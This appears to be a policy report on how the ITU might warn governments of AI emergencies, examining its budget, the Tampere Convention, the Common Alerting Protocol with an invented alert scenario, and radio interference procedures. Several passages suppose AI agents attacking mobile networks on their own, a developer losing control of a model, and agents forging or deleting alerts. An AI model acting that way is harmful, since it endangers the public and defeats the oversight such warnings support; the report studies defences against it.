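The Council was clearly slower than the secretariat. It could not hold its June 2020 session in Geneva as planned, so councillors conferred online and settled urgent matters by correspondence. The secretariat's twelve-day response was good for a pandemic that lasted years, but it would be too slow for an intrusion that was over in a weekend. The ITU also sends communications equipment after natural disasters, but that work starts with a government's request and has its own legal basis.

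### Money and staff

The ITU's income has barely covered its existing work. Each member state chooses how many contributory units to pay, and the value of a unit has been 318,000 Swiss francs (CHF) since 2006. According to the ITU's *Draft Financial Plan for 2028-2031* (2026), consumer prices in Geneva rose by 10.5% between January 2006 and January 2026. Had the unit kept pace with prices, contributions over the four years of the plan would be CHF 54.6 million higher. In January 2025 the secretariat asked for an increase in the ITU's *Proposal for an increase in the contributory unit* (2025), but the Council provisionally left the amount unchanged.

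The ITU (2025) drafted a balanced budget of CHF 333.2 million for 2026–2027. The Council approved a version that required the secretariat to save a further CHF 6 million. By May 2026, the secretariat had found half of that by spending less on travel and consultants, according to the ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). Several councillors wanted it to cut its use of consultants further.

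The ITU's AI work depends partly on such contracts. The Secretary-General asked for CHF 1 million of the organisation's 2025 surplus to pay for 18 consultants and short-term project staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027. The surplus was CHF 11.44 million, which Alexander credits to Bogdan-Martin's spending controls and savings from AI translation. The ITU secretariat's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) also lists higher interest income, strong sales of publications and favourable changes in staff liabilities, and describes the gains as largely one-off.

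The Council agreed. The money comes to about CHF 56,000 per person over up to two years, so these can hardly be full-time posts for the whole period. The request describes work on publicity, finding sponsors, running an online network, maintaining a database of standards, and training. None of the 18 would investigate incidents or answer alerts. In the resolution approving the money, the Council also instructed the Secretary-General to report to PP-26 on how to sustain AI for Good, which suggests that councillors did not regard its funding as secure.

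Permanent staff also do AI work. The ITU reported to its Council that a 2025 review had identified more than 40 of them as active "AI curators" across the organisation. That is a respectable number for an agency of roughly 700 to 800 people, but the curators track projects, events and standards alongside their other duties.

An alert desk staffed around the clock would need at least four full-time staff per seat, because a week has 168 hours, and five or six to cover holidays and sick leave. It would probably need two seats, one for someone who understands networks and one for someone who understands AI models, so ten to twelve people in all. If each cost CHF 200,000 a year, the desk would cost between CHF 2 million and CHF 2.4 million a year, a little over 1% of the ITU's 2025 budget of CHF 164.3 million. An on-call rota would be cheaper but slower. Neither the draft financial plan nor the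 list of uses for the 2025 surplus mentions either arrangement.

The sum is small, but the ITU has struggled to staff work much closer to its core mission. Satellite operators need it to process their network filings, the formal notices through which governments register satellite systems and protect them from interference. In May 2026 processing took about 14 months, and the secretariat aims to return to about four. The Council allocated CHF 1 million for extra staff to clear the backlog. The secretariat also reported that some of this work depended on a single person's expertise. The backlog built up even though satellite filings bring in fees and have legal time limits. An alert desk would bring in no fees, and if it depended on one expert, it would stop working when that person was on leave.

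Voluntary contributions are the usual way to fund work that a tight budget can't cover. The ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026) lists 106 development projects in 2025, worth a combined CHF 79.7 million, and outside partners paid for most of the new ones. Donors generally choose the purpose. In 2025, according to the ITU (2026), Andorra gave CHF 40,000 for child protection online, and Innovate Australia gave CHF 20,000 to sponsor the AI for Good summit. A few governments could fund an alert desk in the same way, much sooner than a new financial plan could. But the desk would then depend on their continued interest, and other members might wonder whose warnings it put first. AI companies have the most money to offer, but the ITU could hardly accept it for a desk that might have to issue warnings about them.

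Long-term funding looks no easier. InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reported from Doha that PP-26 approved the strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031. In the draft sent to the Council in March, the Secretary-General proposed spending about CHF 647 million over the four years, nearly a third of it on radio spectrum. The draft projected a "moderate reduction" in staff and included no stable funding for AI, which would continue to rely on donations and occasional savings. Delegates in Doha could change those allocations, but more money for one priority meant less for another unless income rose.

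A resolution creating an alert service would not come with funding either. In the four years before the 2026 Council, three ITU world conferences adopted resolutions that they estimated would need more than CHF 15 million in extra funding, none of which was in the financial plans.

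## How has the Tampere Convention worked in disasters?

The ITU already does some emergency work, mainly helping countries restore communications after disasters. The main treaty in this field is the Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation and Relief Operations, which governments adopted in Tampere, Finland, in 1998. It is meant to get foreign equipment and technicians quickly into a country that needs them.

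### Radios held at the border

A large disaster can knock out phone networks just when rescuers need them. Foreign relief teams bring their own radios and satellite phones, but customs officers may hold the equipment until somebody produces an import permit, and the telecommunications regulator may forbid its use without a licence. These rules normally make sense, because an unlicensed transmitter can interfere with other services, but after an earthquake they can leave rescuers unable to talk to one another.

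After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, customs clearance in Sri Lanka and Indonesia became so slow that hundreds of containers of relief goods were still waiting when many of the tents and blankets inside were no longer needed. Indonesian customs reportedly still held more than 400 containers in January 2006, according to *Law and legal issues in international disaster response* (2007), a study by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC). The Tampere Convention does not cover tents and blankets, but the IFRC found that telecommunications equipment, food, medicines and vehicles often had similar problems.

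Experts meeting in Tampere in 1991 called for a treaty on disaster communications. Governments adopted one there on 18 June 1998, and 33 states signed it that day. Some delegations wanted it to take effect only once half the members of the UN or the ITU had joined, while others wanted it in force as soon as possible. They agreed that 30 states would have to join. The Convention entered into force on 8 January 2005, thirteen days after the Indian Ocean tsunami.

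### Who has joined

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Tampere Convention* lists 50 parties, about a quarter of the ITU's membership. They include Canada, France, India and the United Kingdom. The United States, Russia, Germany, Italy and Brazil signed the treaty but have not ratified it, so it does not bind them. China and Japan are not listed at all.

The Tampere Convention has gained parties slowly. The IFRC's *Regulation of Emergency Telecommunications* (2005) counted 32 in November 2005. Only Cabo Verde and Saudi Arabia have joined since Albania did in September 2014. The ITU's guide *How to become a party or be bound by the Tampere Convention* (2025) explains that a new state only has to deposit one signed document with the UN, although its parliament may need to approve first. The guide closes with remarks for Rwanda, which is not yet a party.

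Countries can stay out of the Convention without opposing it. In 2000 the Irish government told its parliament that it would wait for the European Union to settle whether the European Community could also join, and Ireland did not accede until 2007. Other governments may have had more urgent business. Even so, the numbers are discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on AI alerts. Few treaties have a less controversial purpose than helping disaster victims with radios, yet the Convention took 14 years from the first call to entry into force. The United States and China, where many of the leading AI companies are based, remain outside it.

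### How a request works

Article 4 of the Convention, reproduced in the IFRC's *Tampere Convention* (2020), lets a party that needs telecommunication assistance ask any other party for it, either directly or through an operational coordinator. The requesting party must say what kind of help it needs and how much. The coordinator must immediately pass any request it receives to the other appropriate parties. A party that asks another government directly must tell the coordinator as soon as possible.

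Each government that receives a request must promptly decide whether to help and on what terms. It may refuse, or ask for payment if both sides agree on the terms in writing beforehand. Companies and relief organisations may also provide help, but only a state may request it. The requesting state can reject all or part of an offer and keeps the right to direct and supervise the work on its territory. Either side can end the assistance at any time by written notice.

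Once the requesting state has accepted a foreign team, it gives the team legal protections, as far as its own law allows. Team members have immunity from arrest and legal process for acts directly related to the assistance. They do not pay tax on the work, and the authorities may not seize their equipment. The protections cover staff of non-state bodies as well as foreign officials, which was new for a treaty of this kind.

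Under Article 9, parties agree to reduce or remove rules that restrict importing equipment, using radio frequencies or moving technicians. They can do this by clearing equipment before a disaster, accepting another country's licences or temporarily suspending a rule. But the duty applies only "when possible, and in conformity with their national law", so a reluctant government can easily avoid acting.

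The UN Emergency Relief Coordinator, the UN's senior humanitarian official, is the convention's operational coordinator, and the ITU gives technical support. According to the ITU's *Annotated Text of Selected Articles of the Tampere Convention* (2007), earlier drafts also provided for a technical coordinator, a post the ITU might have held, but the ITU did not support the idea and the drafters dropped it. The commentary gives no reason. Still, the ITU preferred a supporting role in a field much closer to its expertise than AI.

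### Would an AI emergency count?

The Convention does not mention AI, but it defines a disaster broadly, as "a serious disruption of the functioning of society" that poses a significant and widespread threat to life, health, property or the environment. The cause can be "accident, nature or human activity", and the disruption can develop suddenly or over a long time.

An attack by AI agents that shut down electricity and mobile networks in two countries would clearly qualify as a disaster under the convention. It would count as human activity if somebody had ordered it, and probably as an accident if the agents had acted on their own. Officials could ask for help without first establishing that AI was involved, which they would have to do with a service limited to AI.

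The Convention is difficult to apply to AI emergencies because it defines a disaster as a serious disruption of the functioning of society. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no such disruption, and an AI emergency may call for action well before anything has visibly failed. The treaty also covers measures to predict and prevent disasters, which allows for some preparation, but a government would have to persuade others that a disaster was coming.

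Article 3 is the convention's closest provision to an emergency alert. It says the parties should make it easier to use telecommunications for "the sharing of information about natural hazards, health hazards and disasters" and for informing the public, especially communities at risk. Natural hazards include earthquakes, floods and plagues of insects. A health hazard is an outbreak of disease or another event that poses a significant threat to life or health and could lead to a disaster.

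The article would therefore cover some AI dangers at an early stage. A pathogen made with a chatbot's help would be a health hazard, and AI agents breaking into hospital systems probably would be too. Agents emptying bank accounts would be neither a natural nor a health hazard, so the article would cover information about them only once the damage amounted to a disaster, when a warning would be much less useful.

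Even when the article covers the subject, it does not oblige a government to report anything. It sets no deadline and does not say what a report should contain. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is more precise about when it applies. It covers any accident at a party's facilities from which a release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur" (Sommario, *The International Legal Framework for Disaster Response and Recovery Activities*), so it can apply before any harm occurs.

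The Tampere drafters also chose the word "disaster" over "humanitarian crisis" because they feared that governments would not adopt a treaty that covered armed conflict. An AI attack could raise the same problem, because if the victim suspected another government of being behind it, officials might disagree about whether it was a disaster or a hostile act.

The Convention would be more useful for repairs after an AI attack. A country that had lost its networks could request satellite terminals, spare capacity and engineers. Specialists investigating why an AI model had misbehaved would fit less easily, because the treaty covers assistance with telecommunications. If the model's developer offered engineers, the host government might hesitate to grant them immunity. The immunity would cover only their work on the networks and would not protect the company from claims over what its model had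 done, but it could still be hard to explain to the public.

A planned general treaty on protecting people in disasters may not fill the gap. According to the IFRC, governments intend to conclude it by the end of 2027, working from draft articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The draft's definition of a disaster, which Sommario quotes, covers human-made disasters but describes an event "resulting in" widespread death, suffering, displacement or large-scale damage. If governments keep that wording, it will be a poor basis for a warning sent before the harm occurs.

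### Use in practice

It is unclear whether any state has formally invoked the Tampere Convention. The ITU's *Tampere Convention Ratification and Implementation* (2022), a presentation that promotes the treaty to governments, does not name a case. It lists the lack of any process for activating the Convention as one of the difficulties, so an official who wanted to invoke it might not know whom to call or what document to sign.

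According to the same presentation, customs officers in countries that have ratified the Convention often do not know about it or do not feel able to apply it. Their caution is reasonable, because ITU training material explains that they can act on a treaty only if national law instructs and authorises them to. Some parties have never passed such a law. A relief worker could therefore arrive in a country that has been a party for 15 years and still face the ordinary import rules.

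The Logistics Cluster, which coordinates supplies for humanitarian operations, advises relief workers in *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)* that a party to the convention cannot impede telecommunications once it has declared an emergency and accepted UN help. The treaty does not require a declared emergency, and its qualified wording leaves governments more discretion than this advice suggests.

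Governments can also get help without the Convention. Nepal signed it in 1999 but has not ratified it. When an earthquake struck in 2015, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, a network of organisations that share communications services in relief operations, sent expertise and equipment, according to *Mobile Networks in Challenging Markets* (2015) by the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. A ministry that can let equipment in through an existing relief channel has little reason to cite a treaty.

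The attempt to prepare for disasters also fell short. Article 8 requires each party to tell the coordinator which authorities can request, offer and accept assistance, and which can identify the resources available. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom worried about the cost of keeping inventories. Other delegates pointed out that in some countries private bodies held the equipment and no law required them to disclose it. By 2007 the UN had tried several times to add telecommunication resources to its register of disaster capacities but had not finished. Experts suggested collecting only the names of the authorities.

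An AI alert service would probably have the same problem with developers' records, because a government cannot promise an international body information it has no power to demand.

### Equipment after two storms

The ITU promotes the treaty and also sends equipment itself. Its report to the 2026 Council, which covers October 2022 to December 2025, says the ITU provided equipment and technical support after Hurricane Julia hit Central America in October 2022 and after Cyclone Freddy struck south-eastern Africa in February and March 2023. The report's summary doesn't give quantities or arrival dates.

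Cyclone Freddy did most of its damage in Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique, none of which is a party to the Tampere Convention. The ITU could evidently help without the convention. In 2002, its members had already passed a resolution at the development conference in Istanbul calling for the ITU to become more involved in emergency communications.

This experience would be valuable after an AI attack on networks, because the ITU knows which equipment works when ordinary networks fail and has contacts in the ministries that must let the equipment in. But it does not show that the ITU could detect an emergency or decide to warn others about one. Weather services track a cyclone for days, and a government that asks for satellite phones already knows that its networks are down. Relief deployments give the ITU no practice at noticing that failures in several countries have the same cause.

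The ITU's preparatory work is more relevant. Between 2022 and 2025 it helped 28 countries with national emergency telecommunications plans, which set out who does what when networks fail. It also publishes a guide to table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary disaster. Both the plans and the exercises could include an AI attack without any change to the ITU's treaties, and a ministry could use an exercise to check quite cheaply whether its contact list was out of date.

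### What PP-26 decided

Business News This Week (2026) reported that emergency and humanitarian communications were among the main agenda items when PP-26 opened. The conference's decisions mostly continue the ITU's existing work. Members agreed to help identify urgent connectivity needs for humanitarian aid in emergency areas, which means finding out who has lost contact after a disaster and what they need.

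Members applied the phrase "for all hazards" to emergency and disaster systems. On its face, the phrase is broader than the Tampere Convention's natural and health hazards, and it would include a dangerous AI system unless the resolution itself narrows it. The ITU already helps with public warnings through Early Warnings for All, a UN initiative, so the delegates may have been thinking mainly of storms and floods.

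A separate decision on the resilience of digital infrastructure could matter as much in an AI emergency. According to IT-Online, members want to strengthen submarine cables, land networks and satellite systems through technical assistance, research and sharing good practice. Networks that recover quickly would limit the harm from an AI attack, and governments would need working networks to receive any warning.

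## Could the Common Alerting Protocol carry AI alerts?

A warning about an AI emergency would have to reach government offices that use different languages, software and networks. Emergency services have faced a similar problem for decades, and many now use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a standard warning format that the ITU publishes as a recommendation. An AI alert service could use CAP instead of negotiating a new format, if CAP suits AI emergencies.

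### Where the format came from

CAP began in the United States. In November 2000 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, recommended a standard way to collect and relay warnings of every kind automatically. More than 130 emergency managers and technical experts began working on one in 2001 and tested drafts in Virginia and California over the next two years. OASIS, a non-profit consortium that writes open data standards, received the draft in 2003 and adopted CAP 1.0 in 2004.

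OASIS finished the text of CAP 1.1 in 2005. ITU's *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.1)* (2007) records that a study group agreed in April 2007 that this version was ready, and the ITU approved it as Recommendation X.1303 on 13 September. This took nearly five months on an approval route that typically takes about two, even though the text was already finished. OASIS adopted the current version, CAP 1.2, in July 2010, and the ITU approved it as Recommendation X.1303 bis in March 2014. The ITU's summary (2014) mentions a compact binary form of the messages as well as the usual text form.

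The ITU's approval shows that its members accept CAP, but OASIS did most of the design work. Anybody who wanted to change the format for AI would have to persuade both organisations or let their versions diverge.

### What a CAP message contains

*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (OASIS, 2010) defines four kinds of message segment. The alert segment identifies the message, its sender and the time it was sent. The info segment describes the event and tells people what to do, and a message can contain several, for example one in each language. A resource segment adds a file such as a map, and an area segment describes the affected place.

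Some CAP fields take free text, but for the most important ones the sender chooses from a fixed list, so that software can sort and forward a message without interpreting prose. The status field separates real events from exercises, tests and drafts. The message type is Alert for the first message, Update or Cancel for later ones, Ack to confirm receipt and Error to reject a message. The scope can be Public, Restricted (people with a known operational need) or Private (listed addresses only). OASIS uses the words warning, alert and notification interchangeably, so the scope field is what separates a notice to officials from a warning to the public.

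The category field has twelve entries, including weather, fire, health, infrastructure and security. Three more fields grade the event:

- Urgency is how soon people should act: Immediate, Expected (within the next hour), Future or Past.
- Severity runs from Minor to Extreme, according to the threat to life or property.
- Certainty is Observed if the event has happened or is under way, Likely above about 50%, Possible at or below that, and Unlikely near zero.

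A sender can enter Unknown for an alert's urgency, severity or certainty. The response type gives the recommended action in a word, such as Shelter, Evacuate, Monitor or AllClear.

Senders may add a digital signature, a code that lets recipients check who signed the message and whether anybody has changed it since. Software that cannot check a signature must still process the message, though it should tell the user that it could not check. This rule makes sense for tornadoes, because an unverified warning is better than none, but it is more worrying for alerts about AI agents that might be able to forge them.

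### A fictional AI alert

Suppose that in March 2028 the cyber agency of Norland, an invented country, finds intruders in the servers that control two of its mobile networks. Operators in two other countries report the same problem. All the affected operators use a program called NetManage, also invented. The intruders work so fast, on so many servers at once, that the agency suspects they are AI agents, but it does not know who runs them. The agency signs the following message and sends it to the ITU, which forwards it to governments and operators.

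| Field | Entry | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| identifier | NOR-20280314-01 | The agency's own number for the message |
| sender | alerts@cyber.norland.example | Must be unique worldwide |
| sent | 2028-03-14T02:40:00-00:00 | 02:40 UTC |
| status | Actual | A real event, not a drill |
| msgType | Alert | The first message about this event |
| scope | Restricted | The intruders may be reading the news |
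| restriction | Government contact points and mobile operators only | Free text |
| category | Infra, Security | Infra includes telecommunications; there is no entry for AI |
| event | Intrusion into mobile network control servers | Free text |
| responseType | Execute, Assess | Carry out a planned action and evaluate the information |
| urgency | Immediate | Operators should act now |
| severity | Severe | Emergency calls could fail |
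| certainty | Observed | True of the intrusion, but not of AI's role in it |
| expires | 2028-03-14T14:40:00-00:00 | Twelve hours after sending |
| headline | Disconnect NetManage servers from the internet now | OASIS suggests a limit of 160 characters |
| description | Intruders control servers at operators in three countries. Their speed suggests AI agents. We do not know which model. | Free text |
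| instruction | Disconnect the servers, save their logs and call us before reconnecting. | Free text |
| contact | Norland duty officer, with a telephone number | Somebody must answer at any hour |
| areaDesc | Any network that runs NetManage, in any country | The field is meant for a place |

By 06:10 the fictional developer Larkspur AI has found in its logs that a customer's agents were connecting to the servers. The agency sends a second message with a new identifier and the type Update. Its references field lists the sender, identifier and time of the first message so that software can link the two. The agency also names Larkspur's model in the description and attaches a list of internet addresses to block.

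An update replaces the earlier message, so the agency has to repeat the instruction to disconnect the servers. Otherwise, an officer who came on duty at seven and opened only the latest message would miss it.

Two days later, Larkspur has stopped the agents and the maker of NetManage has released a fix. The agency sends a message of type Cancel. A CAP cancellation can consist of just the alert segment, but then recipients would not know whether the danger had passed or the alert had been wrong from the start. The agency therefore adds an info segment with the urgency Past, the response type AllClear and an instruction to install the fix before reconnecting.

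### What fits and what does not

CAP already has much of what AI alerts need. The agency can warn operators without telling the public, revise the message as it learns more, and ask each recipient to acknowledge it with an Ack message. The Exercise status would let the ITU run drills in the same format as real alerts. CAP also records severity and certainty in separate fields, which is useful because an AI emergency may be extreme but poorly understood in its first hours.

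Several info segments would let the ITU send one alert in its six official languages, but someone would still have to translate it accurately. The CAP specification includes a bilingual sample alert about a missing child, in which the Spanish text renders the child's red shorts as "cortocircuitos", or electrical short circuits. A similar mistake in an instruction to a network operator could cause serious damage.

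In the example, the agency is sure of the intrusion but only suspects that AI was involved, and a CAP info segment can hold only one certainty value. A second segment for the same place and language may add to the first but not override it. The agency therefore has to explain its doubt about AI in the description, where software will not detect it.

The area segment fits worse because CAP was made for hazards that can be mapped with polygons, circles and altitudes, whereas an AI model may run on servers in several countries and attack targets in others. In the example, the people at risk are those with a particular program, wherever they are. The sender can leave the area out or describe it only in words, as in a sample alert in the specification that covers the whole United States "and interests worldwide". Software that selects recipients by location could not use such a description.

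CAP also has no field for the AI model or its developer. The sender often won't know either at first. In December 2025, the non-profit The Future Society held a meeting of 36 experts in London on serious AI incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, its account of the meeting, reports that investigators frequently cannot tell which system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it is running. But once they identify the model, every other user of it needs to be told.

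CAP does little to keep alerts confidential. Its restriction field is free text, so one office may interpret "operators only" more loosely than another. OASIS removed encryption from CAP shortly before adopting version 1.2, so anyone who intercepts a message can read it unless the sender uses an encrypted connection. A signature proves who sent the message but does not hide its contents.

The severity field suits some AI dangers better than others. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) devised eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. They argue that three kinds of event should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer losing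 control of a model. CAP can carry alerts about these events because its severity field grades the threat, and a sender can set the urgency to Future.

CAP would cope less well with harm that builds up from many small cases. Gomez and colleagues describe an episode in which the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. On their detailed five-point scale, the episode scored 3 in several categories of harm and did not reach 4 in any, although regulators treated it as severe. A CAP sender who had to judge the threat to "life or property" would find it even harder to choose a high grade. Gomez and colleagues also point out that some harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental health, have no clear beginning or end. An alert that expires after twelve hours is unsuitable for those harms, few of which would meet the definition of an emergency anyway.

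### Adding AI fields through a profile

A group of users can adapt CAP by writing a profile, a set of extra rules on top of the standard. The US government uses one for its national alert system, which OASIS published as *Common Alerting Protocol, v. 1.2 USA Integrated Public Alert and Warning System* (2009). MeteoAlarm, a European service that brings together national weather warnings, has another. In *Leveraging the Common Alerting Protocol and Cell Broadcast Technology* (2025), Gray, Hartley and colleagues explain that MeteoAlarm's members share three colour codes for 14 hazards, and that the latest profile lets them add the weather's expected effects to the forecast.

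An AI profile could put new information in CAP's event code and parameter fields. Both accept any name and value, so the additions would not break existing software.

| Gap in CAP | What an AI profile could add |
|---|---|
| No AI category | An agreed list of event codes, such as "AI intrusion" or "model weights stolen" |
| No model or developer | Optional parameters for the model's name, version and developer, with "unknown" allowed |
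| One certainty value | A parameter for the certainty that AI is involved, using CAP's own five values |
| Area tied to a place | A parameter for the affected software or service, and a standard phrase for "no geographic limit" |
| Vague confidentiality | A fixed list of sharing levels in place of free text |
| Optional signature | A rule that every sender must sign |

A new category would be harder to add, because the category field accepts only the twelve listed entries. Software that checks messages against the standard would reject one with the category "AI". Adding it to the list would require a new version of CAP. The last revision took almost six years, from April 2008, when OASIS asked users for comments on version 1.1, to March 2014, when the ITU approved version 1.2. The lack of an AI category may not matter much, since a hospital first needs to know that patients are at risk, which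 the Health category already covers.

The rules on naming developers would probably cause the most argument. Naming the model helps recipients find it on their own systems, but the name will spread quickly, and a wrong one may hurt a company that had nothing to do with the attack. A sensible profile would allow a name only if the developer had confirmed it or the sender gave a certainty value for it.

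### Threat data and report forms

Cyber teams already share technical details in their own formats. The best known is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which OASIS also maintains. A STIX file links objects such as an attacker, malicious software, an internet address to look for or a recommended defence. Security software can read the file and start blocking the address without waiting for a person.

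STIX solves some of the problems with CAP. Its software object has fields for name, version and vendor, which could identify an AI model and its developer. Senders can attach a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each object, so the Norland agency could report high confidence in an address and low confidence in who controlled it. Many teams also mark files with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing rules in which red limits a file to named recipients and clear lets anyone see it.

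A STIX file is poorly suited to urgent alerts because it has no field for how urgently people should act, and a minister's office would struggle to read it. An alert service could use both formats by sending a short CAP message containing instructions and a resource segment that links to the STIX file. The sender can include a digital fingerprint so that recipients can check they have the right file. CAP 1.2 prescribes SHA-1 for this, but researchers showed in 2017 that two different files can be made to share a SHA-1 fingerprint, so an AI profile should add a stronger one.

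The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has designed a form for a different purpose, reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) draws on 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal on product recalls, and keeps 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm.

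The optional questions include the name and version of the AI system, its developer, the date and the country. A report can be complete without naming the model, so victims and outsiders can use the form. Other optional questions cover the system's licence, its training data, the principles at stake and the steps to reproduce the incident. These are useful for research but would only slow down an officer writing an alert.

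The OECD's severity options run from hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm, through incident to disaster. The form has no field for how soon people must act or for instructions to others, though submitters can describe what they have already done. Perset and colleagues say that the framework gives no guidance on what to do after an incident. They expected the OECD to try it out in its AI Incidents Monitor, which at the time collected cases from news reports and did not yet accept submissions from the public.

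In the Norland case, the agency could send a CAP message with a headline, a telephone number and an instruction to operators to disconnect their servers. It could fill in the OECD form the following week, when it knew more, to help researchers find out why the agents attacked. If an AI profile used the OECD's terms for types of harm, and the developer and model fields matched, officials could copy much of the alert into the report. The 2024 Kaleidoscope paper proposed that the ITU encourage similar common protocols.

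### Who already uses CAP

The number of countries that use CAP depends on what counts as use. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *CAP Implementation by Country/Territory* (2023) separates countries with a working national system from those still building one. Some others have only hosted an introductory workshop, and some take part through MeteoAlarm.

Figures for warning systems in general are easier to find than figures for CAP. *Number of countries with multi-hazard early warning systems reaches record high* (Pack, 2025) reports a United Nations count of 119 countries with such systems, or 60% of the total. These systems do not have to use CAP, so the count does not show how widely CAP is used.

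The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, has promoted CAP for years. Gray and colleagues write that its new early-warning regulations require CAP. But in a letter dated 3 August 2026, the WMO (2026) told its members that the regulations "recommend" routine use, and asked them to use CAP "where feasible".

A recipient also needs to know that the sender of a CAP message has the right to issue warnings. The WMO and the ITU developed a Register of Alerting Authorities for this purpose. Each organisation on the register puts its unique identifier in its CAP messages. WMO members submit the records, and only named editors who have been given access by WMO staff can change them. The WMO (2024) counted 148 countries with updated records.

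The WMO's register of alerting authorities is probably the most useful precedent for an AI service. It shows that most governments will tell an international body which of their offices may issue warnings, and the ITU helped to build it. But the register covers weather, water, climate and related environmental hazards, and the WMO's usual contacts are national weather services. Each government would have to decide which office speaks for it on AI, and many countries have no obvious candidate. The ITU could copy the register's design, but it would have to collect the names itself.

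### The ITU's part in Early Warnings for All

The ITU does most of its work on public warning through Early Warnings for All, a programme the UN Secretary-General launched in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with an early warning system by 2027. The ITU leads the programme's work on getting warnings to people. It favours cell broadcast, which sends a message to every compatible phone in an area within seconds, even when the network is congested, and needs no subscription or app.

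ITU's *Early Warnings for All* (2026), a leaflet for the third quarter of the year, says that 38 countries deploy cell broadcast and around 140 have no inclusive mobile warning system, although mobile networks cover 98.9% of the world's population. The reported number of countries with cell broadcast had fallen from 45 in the third quarter of 2025 (ITU's *Early Warnings for All*, 2025) to 37 in the last quarter (ITU, 2025). Eight countries are unlikely to have switched off their systems within months. The ITU may have stopped counting countries that were still installing theirs, which Gray and colleagues included in their figure of around 44 for early 2025.

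The ITU's role is mainly to advise and train. Its *Emergency Telecommunications* reports that in 2025 it supported 30 countries, gave CAP training to eight and completed seven national feasibility studies of cell broadcast. In Haiti it led a simulation of text alerts with the government and mobile operators, and the authorities have since sent more than 100,000 flood alerts by text.

The ITU contributes the CAP standard, and India shows how widely it can be used when a government invests in it. Gray and colleagues report that India's CAP-based system had sent 68.99 billion text alerts across all 36 states and territories by October 2025. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2026) put the total at over 134 billion in May 2026 and reported that India was testing cell broadcast.

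A service that notified governments of AI emergencies would need much less than this. A country without cell broadcast could still receive a restricted CAP message, as long as one office had the software to open it and somebody on duty to read it. Early Warnings for All would matter more when an AI emergency required a public warning, because many countries have no inclusive mobile system for sending one.

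### False and failed alerts

During a drill on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. He later said he had believed the attack was real. The agency cancelled the alert within minutes, which kept it from reaching more phones, but staff had no correction ready, and people who had already read the alert had to wait 38 minutes for one on the same channel.

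Under the CAP specification, officials should retract a false alarm by sending a cancellation that refers to the original alert. Dialling systems then stop calling people, and broadcasters pass on the cancellation. Hawaii stopped sending its false missile alert but took 38 minutes to send people a correction. An AI alert service should write its correction templates before it sends its first alert, especially if its messages may name a company, because that company's shares could fall a long way in 38 minutes.

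Los Angeles County had a different failure on 9 January 2025, when an evacuation warning meant for people near a wildfire went to phones across the county, which has nearly ten million people. Staff had marked the right area, but their software failed to pass it on to the federal alert system. This is a concern for AI alerts because many would have no meaningful area to mark. An AI profile would have to state what software should do when the area is missing, and the safest rule is to send the message only to listed contacts.

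A warning can also come too late. On the morning of 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for heavy rain in the Valencia region, but the regional government did not send an alert to phones until 20:11. By then many people were trapped, and the floods killed more than 200. Better message fields would not have made the alert arrive sooner, because officials sent it late. Officials deciding whether to warn about an AI system would usually have less evidence than a rainfall forecast provides.

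Attackers can also misuse alerting equipment. In February 2013, hackers broke into a Montana television station's alerting equipment, which still had its factory password, and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. A signature on incoming messages would not have stopped them, since they were already inside the station's system. AI agents that had broken into a government's network could similarly send a false AI alert, or delete a real one before anybody saw it. Contact points would need a second way to check, such as calling a telephone number stored before the emergency.

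## What does radio interference show about incident reporting?

The Common Alerting Protocol sets the format of a warning once somebody has decided to send it. The ITU's much older system for radio interference covers the earlier stages, in which one government tells another that something is wrong. The Radio Regulations, the treaty on the use of radio frequencies, date from 1906. Article 15 sets out what governments should do when a signal from one country disrupts radio services in another. Governments use it even with countries they are fighting, although some of the interference they report goes on for years.

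### How a report travels

Suppose a station in country A broadcasts to listeners in country B, and a transmitter in country C drowns it out. According to ITU's *Article 15 Interferences*, the receiving station in B gives the station in A all the information that could help find the source. If the case is serious enough, B's government informs A's. A's government then takes the lead, because the broadcast is its service, and it may ask B or other countries for more measurements. Once it has identified the source, it informs C.

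Governments should give the details on a standard form, Appendix 10 to the Regulations, "whenever possible". The form covers the frequency, strength and type of the unwanted signal, when it occurred, where it seems to come from and which station it affects. ITU guidance refers governments to a separate form, Appendix 9, for breaches of the rules in general.

Under Article 15, C's government must acknowledge the message as soon as possible, by the quickest means available. The acknowledgement "shall not constitute an acceptance of responsibility", so an official can reply the same day without waiting for lawyers or an inquiry.

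If the interference continues, A can send C a formal report of an irregularity. It can also send the case to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the radio sector's office in Geneva. A may do this only to keep the Bureau informed, but if it wants the Bureau to act, it must supply the full facts, including technical details and copies of the correspondence. The Bureau then helps look for the source, asks the responsible government to cooperate and reports to the Radio Regulations Board, which can make recommendations to both sides.

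Many cases never get that far. If their governments agree, monitoring stations or operators in the two countries can deal with each other directly.

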